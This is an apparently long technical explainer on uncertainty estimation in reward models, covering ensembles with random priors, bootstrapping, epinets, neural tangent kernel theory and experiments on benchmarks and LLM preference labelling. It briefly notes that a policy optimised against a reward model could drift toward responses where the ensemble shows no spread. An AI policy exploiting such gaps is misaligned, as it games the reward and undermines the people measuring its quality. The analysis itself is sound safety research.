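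In 2022, Dwaracherla and colleagues used the linear setting to separate the effects of priors and bootstrapping. With neither, the members do not differ. With priors alone and the correct mean, the members' covariance is η·C² instead of C. The developer sets η through the variance of the prior draws.

In the example, priors alone give variances of 0.01 and 1. The first is too small because it lacks the 0.09 from the label noise. No single scale for the prior draws makes both variances correct, because multiplying the variance of the draws by ten raises the first to the correct 0.1 but also raises the second to 10.

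Dwaracherla and colleagues turned this into a lower bound. They considered a very large ensemble with the correct mean and measured the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the ensemble's distribution:

expected KL ≥ ½ · sum over directions i of ln[(1 + T·γ̄) / (1 + T·γᵢ)].

T is the number of examples, γᵢ is the expected signal-to-noise ratio in direction i, and γ̄ is the average ratio. The bound is zero if all the ratios are equal. In the example, T·γ is 9 for thoroughness and 0 for length, so the bound is ½·[ln(5.5/10) + ln(5.5/1)], or 0.55. This is roughly the total extra log-loss from using the ensemble instead of the exact posterior to jointly predict a long series of new labels. Even the best single scale gives a variance of 0.055 for thoroughness, which is too small by almost half, and 5.5 for length, which is too large by a factor of 5.5.

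More data need not help. With signal-to-noise ratios of 1 and 0.01 in two directions, the bound grows with the number of examples:

| Examples | Lower bound on expected KL |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.57 |
| No limit | 1.62 |

Priors alone can be enough if the labels have almost no noise, or if the signal-to-noise ratio is the same in every direction. In the second case, Dwaracherla and colleagues show that the prior draws need a variance of v₀·(1 + T·v₀/v), which grows with the dataset. With both variances at 1 and 1,000 examples, the required variance is 1,001. A developer who tuned the scale on familiar data would arrive at this value, and any direction the data missed would then have a variance of 1,001 instead of 1.

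Preference labels are very noisy. The simulated rater described earlier repeated its answer only 62% of the time. The linear theory is therefore a reason to combine priors with bootstrapping in reward models.

### The epinet version

Osband and colleagues proved a similar result for the epinet in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. In the linear case its output is

r(x, z) = a·x + z·(Bx) + √v₀ · z·(Px).

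Training adjusts the vector a and the matrix B. The columns of P are random unit vectors that never change. Each example also has its own random unit vector cᵢ, and training minimises the average over Gaussian indices z of

(r(xᵢ, z) − yᵢ − √v · cᵢ·z)²,

plus a penalty on a and B. As the number of entries in z grows, the distribution of the trained function over z converges to the exact posterior.

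The vectors cᵢ supply the label noise. For a random z, each product cᵢ·z is standard Gaussian, so √v·cᵢ·z perturbs label i with the required variance v. The perturbations of labels i and j have correlation cᵢ·cⱼ, which approaches zero as the dimension grows because random unit vectors become nearly orthogonal. Similarly, the columns of P provide a nearly independent prior draw for each weight.

The approximation is rough in the published experiments, which use an index with 8 to 30 entries, because two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.35 in 8 dimensions and 0.18 in 30. The mean is exact for an index of any size, but the variance is not. With D entries, the variance for an input that involves many features and has no related data is typically off by a fraction √(2/D), which is 50% for D = 8 and 26% for D = 30.

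In the linear case, a small index also limits the spread, because the product z·(B + √v₀·P)x can vary in at most D independent directions of x. With an embedding of 4,000 numbers and a 30-entry index, at least 3,970 directions have no spread. Ten linear heads similarly differ in at most nine directions. An ordinary response will seldom lie entirely in the directions without spread, but a policy trained to get high scores and low spread could move towards them. Nonlinear epinets are less restricted because their output is not a fixed linear function of the embedding.

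### Very wide neural networks

In a very wide neural network, each weight moves so little during training that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses this fact to examine whether the members of a trained ensemble are samples from a posterior.

Two functions of a pair of inputs matter here. The first, K(x, x′), is the covariance between the outputs of randomly initialised networks at x and x′. The second, the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. For infinitely wide networks with squared loss, very small training steps and noiseless labels Y at inputs X, the trained function is

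f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)·Θ(X, X)⁻¹·(Y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the function before training. The initial differences between members follow K, but the corrections that training makes follow Θ. An exact posterior needs the same kernel in both places.

Neither a standard ensemble nor one with ordinary random priors satisfies this condition. Random initialisation supplies only the variance associated with the last layer, while training changes every layer. He et al. therefore add a fixed random function with covariance Θ − K to each member, which makes each trained network an exact draw from the posterior with prior kernel Θ.

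Suppose there is one training point and one new input. Let Θ be 2 for each input with itself and 1 between the two, and let the corresponding values of K be 1 and 0.8. A standard member's variance at the new input is 1 − 2·(½)·0.8 + (½)²·1 = 0.45. With the added function it is 2 − ½ = 1.5, more than three times as large. He and colleagues prove that the corrected ensemble's variance is never smaller than the standard one's in this limit. They do not conclude that the corrected ensemble is always better, because in practice every model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights matches the truth.

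The result also explains when a trainable network cancels its prior by the right amount away from the data. Θ determines how much it cancels there, so the remaining variance is the posterior variance only if the prior functions also have covariance Θ. Standard random networks generally do not have this covariance.

Tests on finite networks gave mixed support. He and colleagues trained small classifiers on handwritten digits, then tested them on a mixture of digits and images from a different dataset, NotMNIST. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, their corrected ensembles had an error more than 15% lower than the alternatives. They found no clear difference with a convolutional network tested on photographs mixed with pictures of house numbers. To stay close to the theory, they treated class labels as numerical targets, and they had to tune the size of those targets relative to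 the fixed random function. Even with the correction, then, the developer still has to choose a scale, which could trade accuracy on familiar images against caution on unfamiliar ones.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that output heads with the same hidden layers become statistically independent in the limit of infinite width, as if each had its own network. They attribute this to the absence of feature learning, meaning that the hidden layers do not adapt to the data. In a real reward model, the pretrained backbone has learned its features, and any error that comes from them affects all the heads. For a frozen backbone, the theory can at most describe how wide heads vary as functions of the embedding, taking the embedding as given.

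### Measuring uncertainty by copying a random function

A developer can also estimate uncertainty with a random function instead of an ensemble of reward models. The developer trains a second network to copy a random network's outputs on the training inputs, then measures its squared error on other inputs. The error should be small near the training data and larger far from them. Ciosek and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, proved that such estimates never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian method and that they shrink to zero as data accumulate.

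The argument is short if the random function comes from a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Given the function's values at the training inputs, the posterior mean predicts its value elsewhere with the smallest possible expected squared error, which equals the posterior variance. The copying network learns from the same values, so its expected squared error is at least the posterior variance. In a direction with no data and a prior variance of 1, a copy that predicts zero has an average squared error of 1, which matches the posterior variance. A copy that starts with its own random weight of variance 1 has an average squared error of 2, which overstates the uncertainty.

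The guarantee assumes that the hypothetical Bayesian method uses the same random functions for its prior. If the true reward varies with variance 4 in that direction, both estimates are still too low. "Conservative" therefore means cautious compared with that method's posterior, which may itself be overconfident about the reward.

Zanger and colleagues studied random network distillation, a closely related method, in the infinite-width limit. They proved that half the mean squared copying error over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance among K + 1 independently trained networks. A modified target function gives the exact Bayesian posterior instead.

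The copying network never uses the labels, yet its error matches the variance of an ensemble that trains on them. So in this limit, the ensemble's variance depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. The same is true of the linear formula for C, which contains all the inputs x but none of the labels y. Two datasets with the same inputs therefore give the same spread, even if the model fits one well and the other badly.

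### Choices carry less information than numbers

These exactness results all assume numerical labels and squared loss. A reward model learns from choices through the logistic loss, so its posterior is no longer Gaussian and the proof that matches mean and covariance no longer applies. An approximation near the best fit still shows what changes.

A numerical label for the difference in reward between two responses, with noise variance 1, adds ddᵀ to the precision, where d is the difference between their features. A choice between the responses adds p(1 − p)·ddᵀ, where p is the predicted probability that the rater picks the first, and p(1 − p) is at most 0.25. Nine comparisons of answers that differ by one unit of thoroughness therefore add at most 2.25 to the precision, and it takes at least 36 comparisons to match nine numerical labels.

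If raters split about evenly, the variance for thoroughness after nine comparisons is about 0.31 with a prior variance of 1 and 0.40 with a prior variance of 4. With numerical labels, the variances were 0.1 and 0.108. So the developer's choice of scale matters more with preference data, even in directions that the data cover.

The prior matters even more when raters agree. If all nine choose the more thorough answer, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weight on thoroughness grows, and only the prior keeps the weight finite. With a prior variance of 1, the most probable weight is 1.56, and the model predicts that 83% of raters will choose the more thorough answer. With a prior variance of 4, the weight is 2.57 and the prediction is 93%.

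The developer also can't add Gaussian noise to a choice, so must put random weights on the comparisons instead. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and comparisons are plentiful, weights with mean 1 and variance 1 add about as much variance as the label noise would. Several published ensembles use weights of 0 or 2, which meet this condition. In the milder scheme that drops a tenth of the examples, the weights have a variance of 0.11, so they supply only about a ninth of the variance needed from the labels to match the posterior.

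### Offsets that comparisons never correct

Suppose one ensemble member assigns rewards of 3 and 2 to two responses to the same prompt, and another member assigns −1 and −2. Each response's reward has a standard deviation of 2 across the two members, yet both members predict that 73% of raters will prefer the first response.

These members differ by a constant that comparisons cannot determine, and that constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Adding any function b(x) of the prompt alone to the reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged. An embedding encodes both the prompt and the response, so a random prior network's output will usually include a prompt-only term, which gives each member a different offset on each prompt. In the linear case, a feature of the prompt alone cancels in every difference d. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore add no precision in that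 direction, and its variance stays at v₀ even with unlimited data. Ratings on an absolute scale could reduce it.

Measuring the spread of preference probabilities avoids the problem when choosing comparisons to label, but the offsets can still distort a penalty on the spread of individual rewards. In the earlier penalty example, response A had a mean reward of 3.0 and a spread of 1.5, response B had 2.5 and 0.2, and B ranked higher. Adding an independent prompt offset with a standard deviation of 3 raises the spreads to √(9 + 2.25) = 3.35 for A and √(9 + 0.04) = 3.01 for B, so the penalised rewards become −0.35 and −0.51. A now ranks higher, although neither the quality of the responses nor the evidence for it has changed.

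Subtracting a multiple of the variance avoids this reversal, because an independent offset adds the same amount to both variances. A more direct solution is to compare each response with a reference response to the same prompt and compute the spread of the difference. The offset then cancels within each member. But the result depends on the reference. If the members disagree about its quality, every other response to that prompt will look uncertain too.

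### Responses that share an embedding

Offsets create spread in the rewards even where the members agree about the choice. By contrast, when two responses have equal embeddings, the difference between their rewards has no spread, whatever the prior scale or amount of data. This is because the variance of that difference is dᵀCd, where d is the difference between the embeddings, which is zero here.

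Suppose an answer with real sources and one with invented sources share an embedding, and 90% of raters prefer the real sources. Every ensemble member predicts 50%. Collecting a thousand ratings of this pair would change neither the prediction nor the spread, and a system that selects uncertain pairs for labelling would never select this one. On those ratings, the loss would stay at 0.69 per comparison, whereas a model that could tell the answers apart would reach 0.33. Poor fit can therefore reveal a failure that the spread does not, but only on pairs that people have labelled.

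*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) gives a more general version of this argument. According to the paper, a model's uncertainty estimates can be optimal in the worst case only if the model can measure how far a new example is from the training data. A reward head can measure that distance only in the embedding.

An exact posterior over the head's weights does not solve this problem. *Latent Derivative Bayesian Last Layer Networks* gives a one-dimensional example with a Bayesian last layer, which computes a posterior for the final linear layer and treats the features beneath it as fixed. The learned features overfit the sparse data, and the model's epistemic uncertainty was poor. A Bayesian linear head on a reward model's frozen embedding also treats the features as fixed.

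### Small spread around the wrong function

A posterior describes uncertainty within a set of assumptions, and data can make it narrow even when those assumptions are false. Suppose the reward rises by 1 for the first extra unit of length, then falls to 1 below its starting value at five extra units. We fit a linear model to 1,000 noisy measurements of the change from the first unit, with prior and noise variances of 1. Its weight on length is close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.03. For an answer five units longer, it predicts a gain of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The prediction is wrong by 6, or about 38 standard deviations.

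Random linear priors cannot create spread beyond the data because every member is a straight line whose slope the data have fixed. Random neural networks can produce some, because their outputs may bend in different ways there, but the amount of bending depends on the architecture and scale that the developer chose.

The standard model also treats comparisons as independent, which can make the posterior too narrow. Suppose ten raters each give 100 numerical labels for the value of one extra unit of thoroughness. The noise variance is 1, and the variance between the raters' own averages is 0.25. The estimate of the population average has a variance of 0.25/10 + 1/1,000 = 0.026. A model that treats the 1,000 labels as independent gives about 0.001, so its standard deviation is too small by a factor of five. Bootstrapping individual labels also treats them as independent. Resampling whole raters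 would reflect the differences between them, though ten raters would give only a rough estimate.

Raters can also all make the same mistake. If they skim long answers and choose the one that sounds more confident, a reward model can learn to predict their choices perfectly, and more comparisons will narrow its posterior around a reward that favors confident-sounding answers. A more flexible network or a better prior would not help, because the model already predicts the labels correctly. Correcting the error requires a different kind of label, such as judgments from raters who have had time to check the answers.

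## Tests on problems with known answers

The proofs cover linear models and infinitely wide networks, so only experiments can show how the designs behave in ordinary networks. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran most of the controlled tests between 2018 and 2023. They mainly used problems with a known correct label or best action, whereas the correct reward is rarely known. Priors helped most where data or rewards were scarce, and added almost nothing in one test with plentiful but noisy labels. Epinets could barely detect images of things outside their training classes.

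### Predicting several labels together

Osband and colleagues explain their measure of uncertainty with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network gives each label a probability of 0.5, either because people split evenly, like the raters of the tax answers, or because it lacks the data to predict an answer on which everyone would agree. A marginal prediction, which covers a single label, is the same in both cases. A joint prediction gives a probability to every combination of several labels, so it can tell the cases apart:

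| Labels from two people | People split evenly | Network lacks data |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An ordinary network can only multiply its marginal predictions together, which always gives the middle column. An ENN multiplies the predictions at each index and then averages the products:

P(y₁, …, y_τ) = average over z of P(y₁ | x₁, z) · … · P(y_τ | x_τ, z).

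The joint log-loss is −ln of the probability that this formula gives to the labels people chose. Suppose five people label the drawing. One model predicts 0.5 at every index, and another predicts "rabbit" with probability 0.9 at half of its indices and 0.1 at the rest. If all five people choose "rabbit", the first model's joint log-loss is 3.47 and the second's is 1.22. If three choose "rabbit" and two choose "duck", the losses are 3.47 and 5.51. The marginal log-loss is 0.69 per label for both models in both cases. Joint log-loss therefore penalises predictions that vary across indices when people disagree, and predictions that don't vary when people would agree but the model can't yet predict their answer.

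The argument for this measure is that decisions depend on it. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, showed that a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions. Osband and colleagues give two theorems for ENNs. The first is that a model with perfect marginal predictions can still do no better than guessing. Their proof uses τ unknown labels, each 1 or −1, that are certain to be identical. An agent chooses a list a of τ numbers, also 1 or −1, and earns

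1 − ((a₁y₁ + … + a_τy_τ)/τ)².

The best choice is a list of half 1s and half −1s, because the sum is zero whichever label is right, and the agent earns 1. An agent that treats the labels as independent expects 1 − 1/τ from every list, so it has no reason to prefer the balanced ones. With two labels, it picks at random and earns 0.5 on average.

The second theorem shows that good joint predictions limit the agent's expected shortfall in reward. For any reward between 0 and 1, this shortfall is at most √(2·KL), where KL is the gap between the model's expected joint log-loss and the lowest achievable one. A gap of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 0.2, and once the gap reaches 0.5 the bound is uninformative because the shortfall cannot exceed 1 anyway. The bound applies only to inputs on which the gap is small, so a low joint log-loss on a test set gives no guarantee for the responses a policy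 produces later in training.

When joint log-loss is measured on random images, a model needs very large batches to show any advantage, because the labels of two random images are usually nearly independent. The computation needed for testing grows exponentially with batch size. Dyadic sampling avoids this problem by drawing two inputs at random and filling a batch of ten by repeatedly picking one of the two. Osband and colleagues also randomly cropped and flipped each copy of an image so that a model could not exploit exact repeats, and the results were similar.

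In the image tests, every copy of an image has the same label. Joint log-loss therefore doesn't reflect disagreement between labellers, and it favours a model that treats all its uncertainty as epistemic. Researchers later measured joint log-loss on reward models too, but there raters can answer the same question differently.

### Exploring when rewards are rare

The 2018 paper that introduced prior networks tested them on exploration. In its chain tasks, an agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and falls one row per step. At each step it chooses between two actions, one that moves it left and one that moves it right, and which action does which is set at random for each square. Moving right gives a reward of −0.01/N, except in the rightmost square, where the reward is 1. The best policy moves right every time for a total reward of 0.99, and every other policy gets zero or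 less. Random exploration needs on the order of 2^N episodes, or about 10^18 for the largest grid.

Osband and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 small networks to predict future reward. For each episode, the agent picked one member at random and followed its predictions throughout. All the ensembles used bootstrapping. One had no prior mechanism, one pulled each member's weights towards their starting values, and one had additive priors. The tests covered grid sizes from 5 to 60, with five random seeds and up to 500,000 episodes.

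All three ensembles beat an agent that explored by taking occasional random actions, but only the one with additive priors solved the large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, where N is the grid size. Going from size 30 to 60 would therefore take about eight times as long, compared with a billion times for random exploration. The threshold for success was low, as an agent only had to earn the reward in about one episode in eleven. An agent that received a bonus for visiting rarely seen states scaled much worse than the ensemble with additive priors, even with exact visit counts.

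The priors did not have to be accurate for this to work. A random prior almost never leads to the best policy by itself, but it makes some member more likely to try each new state. These results show that disagreement helps an agent explore, but not whether the size of the disagreement matches the members' error.

The same pattern appeared in two harder tasks. In the cartpole swing-up task, a pole hangs from a cart, and the agent earns a reward only while the pole is upright, nearly still and close to the centre. Moving the cart reduces the reward by 0.1. Only the ensemble with additive priors ever earned a positive reward. The bootstrapped ensemble without priors and D4PG, a leading algorithm for continuous control at the time, never did.

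The other task was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. To save computation, the ensemble members shared a convolutional network that processed the screen. Reward heads share a backbone in much the same way, so this is the closest of the paper's tests to a reward model. Osband and colleagues compared several prior scales and found that the prior could be critical to successful exploration, although they averaged over only three seeds.

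### Separating priors from bootstrapping

Exploration combines many predictions with a long series of actions, so it is hard to tell which part of an ensemble's uncertainty helped. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) introduced a simpler benchmark of synthetic classification problems, with labels generated by a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units. The inputs have 2, 10 or 100 dimensions, the training set has between 1 and 1,000 examples per dimension, and the labels have one of three noise levels. The same paper reported that a method's joint predictions on the benchmark, but not its marginal predictions, correlated strongly with its performance in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards.

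In 2022, Dwaracherla and colleagues used the Testbed and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to compare three ensembles. In the plain ensemble, members differed only in their starting weights. Another ensemble added priors, and the third added both priors and bootstrapping. On the Testbed, all three had 100 members, and their marginal predictions were statistically indistinguishable from those of a single network. Their joint predictions differed:

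| Test | Effect of adding priors | Effect of then adding bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Testbed, with settings tuned for each problem | Clear improvement | No further improvement |
| Testbed, with 25% of one class's training labels flipped | Clear improvement | Further improvement |
| CIFAR-10, with the original labels | Clear improvement | None, and harm if each member used half the data |
| CIFAR-10, with 25% of labels changed in five of the ten classes | Almost none | Improvement if each member used 75% or 90% of the data |

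Priors helped most when data were scarce. On Testbed problems with 100 dimensions and little noise, the plain ensemble trained on small sets did little better than a model that always predicts 50%. In the CIFAR-10 tests with original labels, Dwaracherla and colleagues used training sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 50,000 images, and priors helped more on the smaller sets. Priors also helped more with 100 ensemble members than with ten.

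The test with changed CIFAR-10 labels used all 50,000 images, so data were plentiful, but some classes were much noisier than others. Preference data have a similar mixture of clear and contentious cases. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that their priors, small random convolutional networks, were ineffective with corrupted labels. But the test images came from the same source as the training images, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit on unfamiliar inputs.

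Several reward models use ensembles in which each member trains on about half the data. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this scheme did badly on CIFAR-10 because the original labels have little noise and the ensemble had only ten members. Preference labels are far noisier, so the scheme may do less harm there. Bootstrapping made the ensemble less dependent on tuning. With one group of settings for the whole Testbed, the ensemble with both priors and bootstrapping made the best joint predictions.

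The Testbed favors prior functions because the prior networks in these experiments had the same architecture as the networks that generated the labels. The ensemble therefore started with nearly the right distribution over possible answers, apart from its scale. The researchers chose the best-performing scale from a list that depended on the known noise level. Reward models lack this advantage, because no one can draw their priors from the process that generates human preferences. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023), which evaluated a different method on the Testbed, describes the benchmark's problems as small and artificial and treats them as a sanity check. The CIFAR-10 results are stronger evidence that random priors can help on real tasks, because they don't depend on this match between prior and data.

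Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested decision-making in a bandit problem with four options, each described by two features. Reward noise varied between options. At each step, the agent drew one ensemble member and chose the option it rated highest, a method called Thompson sampling. They measured regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. The plain ensemble had by far the most regret. Adding priors reduced it substantially, and adding bootstrapping reduced it further.

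The researchers trained a new ensemble member at every step to avoid the effects of a small ensemble. They gave the bootstrapped version the settings that reproduce the exact posterior, which requires knowing the true prior and the noise of each option. The result therefore confirms the linear theory, but it doesn't show how well the method would work if those settings were wrong.

### Epinets and large ensembles

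Osband and colleagues also tested their epinet on the Testbed. The base network and epinet together were less than twice the size of one ensemble member, yet made much better joint predictions than a plain ensemble of 100. The epinet also compared well with ensembles that had priors, and it used less computation. Its marginal predictions were again about the same as those of the other methods.

The epinet's joint predictions got worse when the prior scale was too small or too large, but its marginal predictions were better at smaller scales. A developer who tuned the scale on ordinary held-out accuracy would therefore tend to choose one too small for good joint predictions. Osband and colleagues adjusted the scale roughly to the amount of training data and the noise level, both of which the tester knows on the Testbed.

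"Epistemic Neural Networks" compared epinets on ImageNet with ensembles of up to 100 separately trained ResNet-50 networks, a standard image classifier with 50 layers. The epinets were added to frozen ResNets with 50 to 200 layers and trained for nine passes through the data, while the ResNets had trained for 90. Adding an epinet barely changed classification error or marginal log-loss, but gave far better joint log-loss than the 100-member ensemble. The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern.

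This is a strong result for the epinet as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the prior contributed. The ImageNet ensembles had neither priors nor bootstrapping, and the epinet also differed from them in architecture and training. A single network using a method designed to model label noise performed nearly as well as the 100-member ensemble, and Osband and colleagues point out that this method can also be written as an epinet.

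The way they measured joint log-loss may also have contributed to the gap. They found that sharpening the epinet's predictions after training, which made the answer at each index more confident, improved joint log-loss considerably. A repeated image always had the same label, so a confident answer at each index carried little risk as long as some indices favoured the right class. When raters disagree, the same sharpening could raise the loss, as it would for the drawing that three people call a rabbit and two call a duck.

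### Images unlike the training data

The spread of a reward model's predictions matters most on responses unlike those raters have compared. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) tested the same ImageNet epinets, without retraining, on three collections of difficult images. ImageNet-A contains images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. ImageNet-O contains images of things that belong to none of the 1,000 training classes. ImageNet-C applies 16 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ordinary test images.

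On ImageNet-A, the epinets were less than 10% accurate, about the same as their base ResNets, but their joint log-loss was much better than that of the ResNets or the ensembles. This can happen because dyadic sampling repeats images within a batch. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 5%, averaged over indices, and the batch contains five copies of the image. If every index gives 5%, the copies add 5·ln 20, or 15.0, to the loss. If one index in twenty gives almost 100% and the others give 0%, the copies add about ln 20, or 3.0.

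A lower joint log-loss can be useful if the developer is about to collect more labels, because it means the model allows for the possibility that the new labels will change its predictions. It doesn't make the current prediction safe to act on. For a reward model, this supports using the spread in predicted rewards to choose which comparisons to label more than it supports relying on the mean reward in policy training.

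The results on ImageNet-O were worse. Lu and colleagues tested whether low confidence could separate these unfamiliar images from ordinary ones, measuring confidence as the probability of the most likely class after averaging over 1,000 indices. The epinets did better than the ResNets and the ensembles, but not much better than random guessing.

This test did not measure the spread directly, but its results limit how large the spread could have been. If the indices had predicted different classes, averaging would have lowered the confidence. So on many of these images, most indices must have predicted the same wrong class. Lu and colleagues suggest that a few features may dominate the prediction when an image belongs to none of the known classes. A padded answer that triggers a reward model's length bias would be similar, with familiar features in an unfamiliar kind of response.

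On ImageNet-C, the epinets again greatly improved joint log-loss but had about the same classification error as the ResNets. Lu and colleagues conclude that epinets are useful but "far from the complete solution", and that handling images like these needs a stronger prior. Training on altered images is one way to provide one.

### Choosing labels for a language model

In 2023, Osband and colleagues used an epinet to decide which examples to label while fine-tuning BERT. They looked at 40 candidates at a time and trained on the four whose predicted probabilities varied most across indices. The tasks came from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The largest task, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

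The baseline was BERT trained on random subsets of the data. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each subset size and chose the best stopping point in hindsight, which made the baseline hard to beat. On MNLI, the epinet version needed about half the labels to match BERT trained on the full dataset. The average saving across all the GLUE classification tasks was also about half.

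The saving came from choosing the examples, because the epinet did not improve BERT when the training examples were chosen at random. Choosing examples by marginal uncertainty, such as a small gap between the two most likely classes, worked less well. With an ordinary BERT model, this method sometimes sped up early learning on MNLI but never reached the full-data baseline. The researchers think it favoured ambiguous examples over informative ones.

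Two methods without a prior network also saved many labels: well-tuned ensembles and dropout, which randomly switches off units in a network to vary its predictions. On MNLI, the epinet did better than both and needed less computation. An earlier paper by Gleave and Irving had concluded that ensembles did not provide useful uncertainty estimates for language models. Irving is an author of both papers.

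Tuning may explain part of the difference. Only one of the five dropout rates that Osband and colleagues tried matched the baseline in all three runs on MNLI. The labels also differ. The researchers describe MNLI as a fixed dataset without noisy labels, which they say makes marginal and epistemic uncertainty highly correlated. The two are less correlated in preference data, so mistaking rater disagreement for missing data would hurt a method's performance more there.

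### Later use and the case for plain ensembles

Researchers in other fields have since adopted epinets. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) describes one in Meta's system for recommending new content. *E-PINNs* (2025) adds one to neural networks that solve physical equations, and *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) uses one to explore while learning to generate objects in proportion to a reward. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) uses BERT with an epinet to choose which texts to label. These applications suggest that epinets are easy to add to existing models, but a successful application doesn't show how much the prior contributed.

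Later papers repeat the original claim about priors. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) calls them a key component and cites the DeepMind work for their effect on joint predictions. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) uses 100 networks with priors and bootstrapping, and describes both as crucial for improving on plain ensembles. These statements are weaker evidence than a new experiment that removed only the priors would be. The tests by He and colleagues, described earlier, came closer to such an experiment but gave mixed results.

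Epinet implementations can also differ. The original uses a single learnable network for all indices. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) instead gives each of 16 members a separate epinet with its own frozen prior, all on one trainable image network. Results from this version may not predict how the original would perform, because it combines an epinet with an ensemble. Most of the direct evidence that priors improve on plain ensembles still comes from the group that proposed them.

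Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, argues that plain ensembles already perform exact Bayesian averaging, using a prior learned from the data. This would help explain why ensembles often do better in practice than networks designed to be Bayesian.

A plain ensemble can therefore be Bayesian without an added random network, but its spread can still be inadequate. The learned prior is a mixture of point masses, so it puts all its weight on individual functions. If those functions are nearly identical far from the data, as in the earlier example with eleven points on a line, averaging over them gives almost no uncertainty there, whatever the true function is.

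## Choosing which answers to compare, with the language model held fixed

In the controlled tests, disagreement was most useful for deciding what to label next. For a reward model, this means choosing which two answers to a prompt a rater should compare. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla et al., 2024) found that choosing well could cut the number of comparisons about tenfold. The language model that wrote the answers stayed fixed, and only the reward model learned. The ensemble had no additive prior networks, so the study tests whether disagreement helps but not whether prior networks are a good way to create it.

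### An earlier proposal in a toy language

Benjamin Van Roy, who co-wrote the study, had worked on a similar idea a year earlier in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023). That paper used an artificial language with only two tokens, which made it possible to measure how far a model's answers were from the ideal ones.

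There was no separate reward model. The reward for an answer was the logarithm of the probability the language model assigned to it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one answer has a probability of 0.03 and another 0.01, the first should win 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01), or 75%, of comparisons between them.

Each member of the ensemble started from a random variation on the pretrained weights. Training pulled each member towards its starting point and bootstrapped the data by giving each example a random weight of 0 or 2. For each prompt, a randomly chosen member wrote both answers for a simulated rater to compare. Over 20 random seeds, the ensemble learned the ideal distribution of answers considerably faster than a single model. Larger ensembles learned faster, but each increase in size helped less.

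### How the 2024 experiment worked

Each round began with 32 prompts from a dataset of requests for help published by Anthropic. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate answers, and a selection method picked two of them. A simulated rater chose between the two. The reward model then trained on a store of the latest 3,200 comparisons, or 100 rounds' worth.

To test a reward model, the researchers used 2,048 new prompts. Gemini Nano again wrote 100 answers to each, and the reward model picked the one with the highest reward. The simulated rater compared this answer with one ordinary answer from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average probability that the rater prefers the picked answer, so a reward model that picked at random would score about 50%.

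Picking the best of 100 answers replaces reinforcement learning, whose results depend on many settings. It also limits how far the system can exploit mistakes in the reward model, because an answer that Gemini Nano generates once in 10,000 attempts appears among the 100 candidates for only about 1% of prompts.

The single reward model had one small head on Gemini Nano's frozen embeddings, and the ensemble had the ten heads described earlier, each regularized towards its starting weights. The study cites the training method in Dwaracherla and colleagues' *Hypermodels for Exploration* for this design, and that paper describes additive priors separately. The ensemble's loss used the same comparisons, equally weighted, for every head, so there was no bootstrapping.

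### Four ways to choose a pair

A small example shows how the selection methods differ. Three ensemble members give these rewards to three candidate answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Mean | 1.67 | 1.33 | −0.83 |

Passive sampling, the usual practice, takes two different answers from the language model without using the reward model. If the three answers are equally likely, it picks each of the three possible pairs a third of the time.

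Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model. It gives each candidate a weight of exp(r/τ), where r is its reward and τ is the temperature, and then draws two candidates with probabilities proportional to their weights. Suppose the model's rewards equal the means in the table. At a temperature of 1, the method picks A and B 87% of the time, and at 0.1 it almost always does. At very high temperatures the weights become equal, which gives passive sampling again.

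For every pair of candidate answers, infomax computes each ensemble member's probability that a rater prefers the first, then picks the pair for which this probability has the highest variance across members.

| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.071 |
| A over C | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.040 |
| B over C | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.116 |

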